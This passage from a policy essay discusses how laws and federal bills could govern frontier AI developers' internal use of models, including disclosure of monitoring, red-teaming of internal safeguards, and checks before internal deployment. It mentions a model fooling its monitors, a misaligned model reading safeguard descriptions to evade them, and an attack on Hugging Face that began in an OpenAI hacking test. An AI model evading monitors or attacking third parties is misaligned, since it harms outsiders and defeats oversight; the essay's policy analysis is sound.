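The hardest question is whether the company must give the EU a detailed report on the model. Kwon and Casper say that for internal systems European regulators would mainly get the general framework, because the report is due only when a company places a model on the market. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of the recital. If internal use counts as placing the model on the market, the report should be due as well, and if it doesn't, most of the Act's duties for models may not apply at all. The company would do well to ask the AI Office before its staff in Dublin start using the model.

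Which laws apply also depends on where the company works on the model. If it kept all that work in California, New York's law would not cover the model, and the EU's probably would not either.

Even with staff in all three places, no official would have to approve anything. The two states would receive the company's conclusions but not the test results behind them, and the public would see only a general description of the company's procedures. This would help somewhat, because a false summary could expose a company to penalties, and a California employee who knew it was false would have legal protection. But the rules would do little to stop a company that sincerely misjudged its own model. OpenAI had no plans to release the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, and it misjudged what that model could do.

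How strict the state rules become will depend partly on how officials apply them. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), argues that California's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. Officials could start by clearly defining "extensive" use, which would take little effort.

### What should a company have to disclose?

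The laws give little detail on what a report on internal use should contain. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a single risk report that would meet the requirements of the EU, California and New York. The report would list evidence for each combination of three risk factors and two kinds of threat, one of which is a malicious insider. To keep the work manageable, a company could usually limit the report to its most capable or most dangerous internal model. The company would give regulators the evidence about insiders confidentially and leave it out of the public summary.

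*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* has more specific questions, which fall into four groups:

- **Capabilities.** How does the internal model compare with the company's public ones, and how much of the company's internal computing does it use?
- **Use.** Which tasks does the model do, and does it work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days? What share of changes to the training system does a human expert review?
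- **Safeguards.** What monitors the model, and has the company tested whether the model can consistently fool the monitors?
- **Governance.** Which uses are forbidden, who has access, and what will the company do if the model behaves worryingly?

Companies would report test scores after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. The question about human review may be the most useful because its answer is a number that outsiders could track across reports. A falling number would be an early sign that people were losing track of how the company builds its models.

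Disclosure can alert competitors to a new model long before release, and a report that a company is shifting most of its computing to internal research might push others to do the same. A description of the safeguards could also help an attacker, or a misaligned model that reads it, get around them. The paper proposes publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders under confidentiality agreements. There is some precedent for involving outsiders. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and found several new vulnerabilities.

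The paper accepts that confidentiality can't protect a company from a regulator that dislikes what the company discloses, but argues that companies still benefit from finding problems before those problems cause an accident. That may persuade a careful company, but companies with the least human review have the most to lose by reporting it, so voluntary disclosure will tend to leave out the cases regulators most need to know about.

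### Two government interventions in June

In June 2026, the US government restricted access to two models without any new law from Congress. It imposed both restrictions at or near release.

The government put export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after Fable 5's public release. The Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

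GPT-5.6 was held up at a slightly earlier stage. CP24's *OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 rollout after Trump administration request* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to offer the model only to government-approved partners at first. McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026) reports that Sam Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". An executive order had already asked certain AI companies to voluntarily submit new models for review. By late July, GPT-5.6 Sol was on general sale.

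The government was therefore examining OpenAI's customers while the more urgent problem was inside OpenAI. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 became public on 26 June. The next day, OpenAI staff let a hacking test continue after an alarm, missing their clearest chance to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. Because OpenAI itself was the user, vetting customers could not have prevented the attack.

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the White House's AI task force, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. How much this adds before release will depend on whether the auditors can see training runs and internal tests or only finished models.

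### The proposals in Congress

Three federal bills under discussion in early December would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, the first of the three bills, in July, seven weeks after publishing a discussion draft (*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*). As introduced, it covered any company that had trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill, wrote that it would let the government suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, and would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Trahan has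 since revised the bill and dropped the limits on stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues consider the new version the least prescriptive of the three bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system under which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the testing. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies. But approval would still come at release, so it would not protect anyone from a model that a company kept for its own use.

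The SAFE AI Act would apply at the earliest stage. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties, which would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The Act would also create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

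That emergency power would start almost at once, but most of the act would take effect after 18 months. If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would increase 32-fold in that time. The regulator would then be enforcing rules on models very different from the ones Congress had in mind. The act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican sponsor.

A narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can develop their successors, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. This would help officials anticipate the problem, but tracking alone would not prevent it.

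Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined another plan in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies, and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his plan would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from its internal coding tools for one day.

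| Proposal | During training | Before internal use | Before public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July version | Covers developers once training starts; government could suspend development | No separate approval | Government could suspend deployment |
| FRONTIER, revised | No binding federal safety standards | No binding federal safety standards | Evaluations and a power to block dangerous models |
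| MONITOR | Licence not yet needed | Licence not needed | Approval required |
| SAFE AI | Possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Government tests | Government tests and a power to block release |
| Amodei's plan | Government could block risky training | Wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | Risk assessment and outside testing |

Only SAFE AI and Amodei's plan set a specific check before internal use, and the two checks would work differently. A government test could find a fault, but it might take only days. A fixed wait gives staff and evaluators time to find faults that a short test misses, though it achieves little if nobody uses the time to look. A developer could do both, and much of the testing could happen during the wait.

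### Objections

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. Established companies can pay for evaluators and lawyers and wait 90 days more easily than a new competitor can, so expensive rules might protect their position even if they did little for safety.

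Anthropic has given its critics some reason for suspicion. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after safety advocates objected.

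The November plan is much less convenient for Anthropic, since it would slow the company's research and let the government block its training runs. The thresholds would also exempt a start-up with little revenue from most of the duties in California and New York, and one that trained no model above 10^26 operations from all of them. The criticism is stronger in the case of a challenger that has just crossed the threshold and has far less money than the leaders. Congress could reduce that problem by paying for the evaluations. Who proposed a rule is a poor guide to whether it would work, and neither the SAFE AI Act's tests nor its liability rules depend on trusting Anthropic.

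The Institute for Security and Technology, discussing an earlier blueprint, warns that a requirement to test before release is only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with every frontier model. Keeping up would be harder if checks were required before internal use, because companies train many models that they never sell. The institute suggests that, with only about five developers to cover, the government might test models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. Officials could also concentrate on each company's most capable model, as the guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommends for risk reports.

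Companies also object on more technical grounds that nobody can say exactly when internal use begins. An engineer might try a new model on one bug, then on ten, and after a month the team depends on it. Legal requirements that apply too early burden ordinary experiments, but if they apply too late, a company can call almost anything research.

Kwon and Casper describe two ways a law could decide when a company must comply before releasing a model. It could look at how the model is used, including whether the company relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive systems, and whether its safeguards are reduced. These criteria closely match the danger, but regulators would depend on the company to report them. Or the law could limit the total computing power a company may spend running a model before it has to comply. That is easier to verify, but a million harmless summaries would count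 for more than a short hacking test. A law could use both, so that the computing limit would still cover companies that understated the risks of their use.

Company practice also suggests that the line is easier to draw than the objection implies. Anthropic chose a point at which to hold back Mythos Preview, and OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by employees. A law could adopt a similar boundary, but it would also have to cover some research, because the attack on Hugging Face began in a test and OpenAI's new review applies only when a model leaves research. A rule would have covered that test if it applied whenever a developer gave a frontier model tools and switched off its safeguards.
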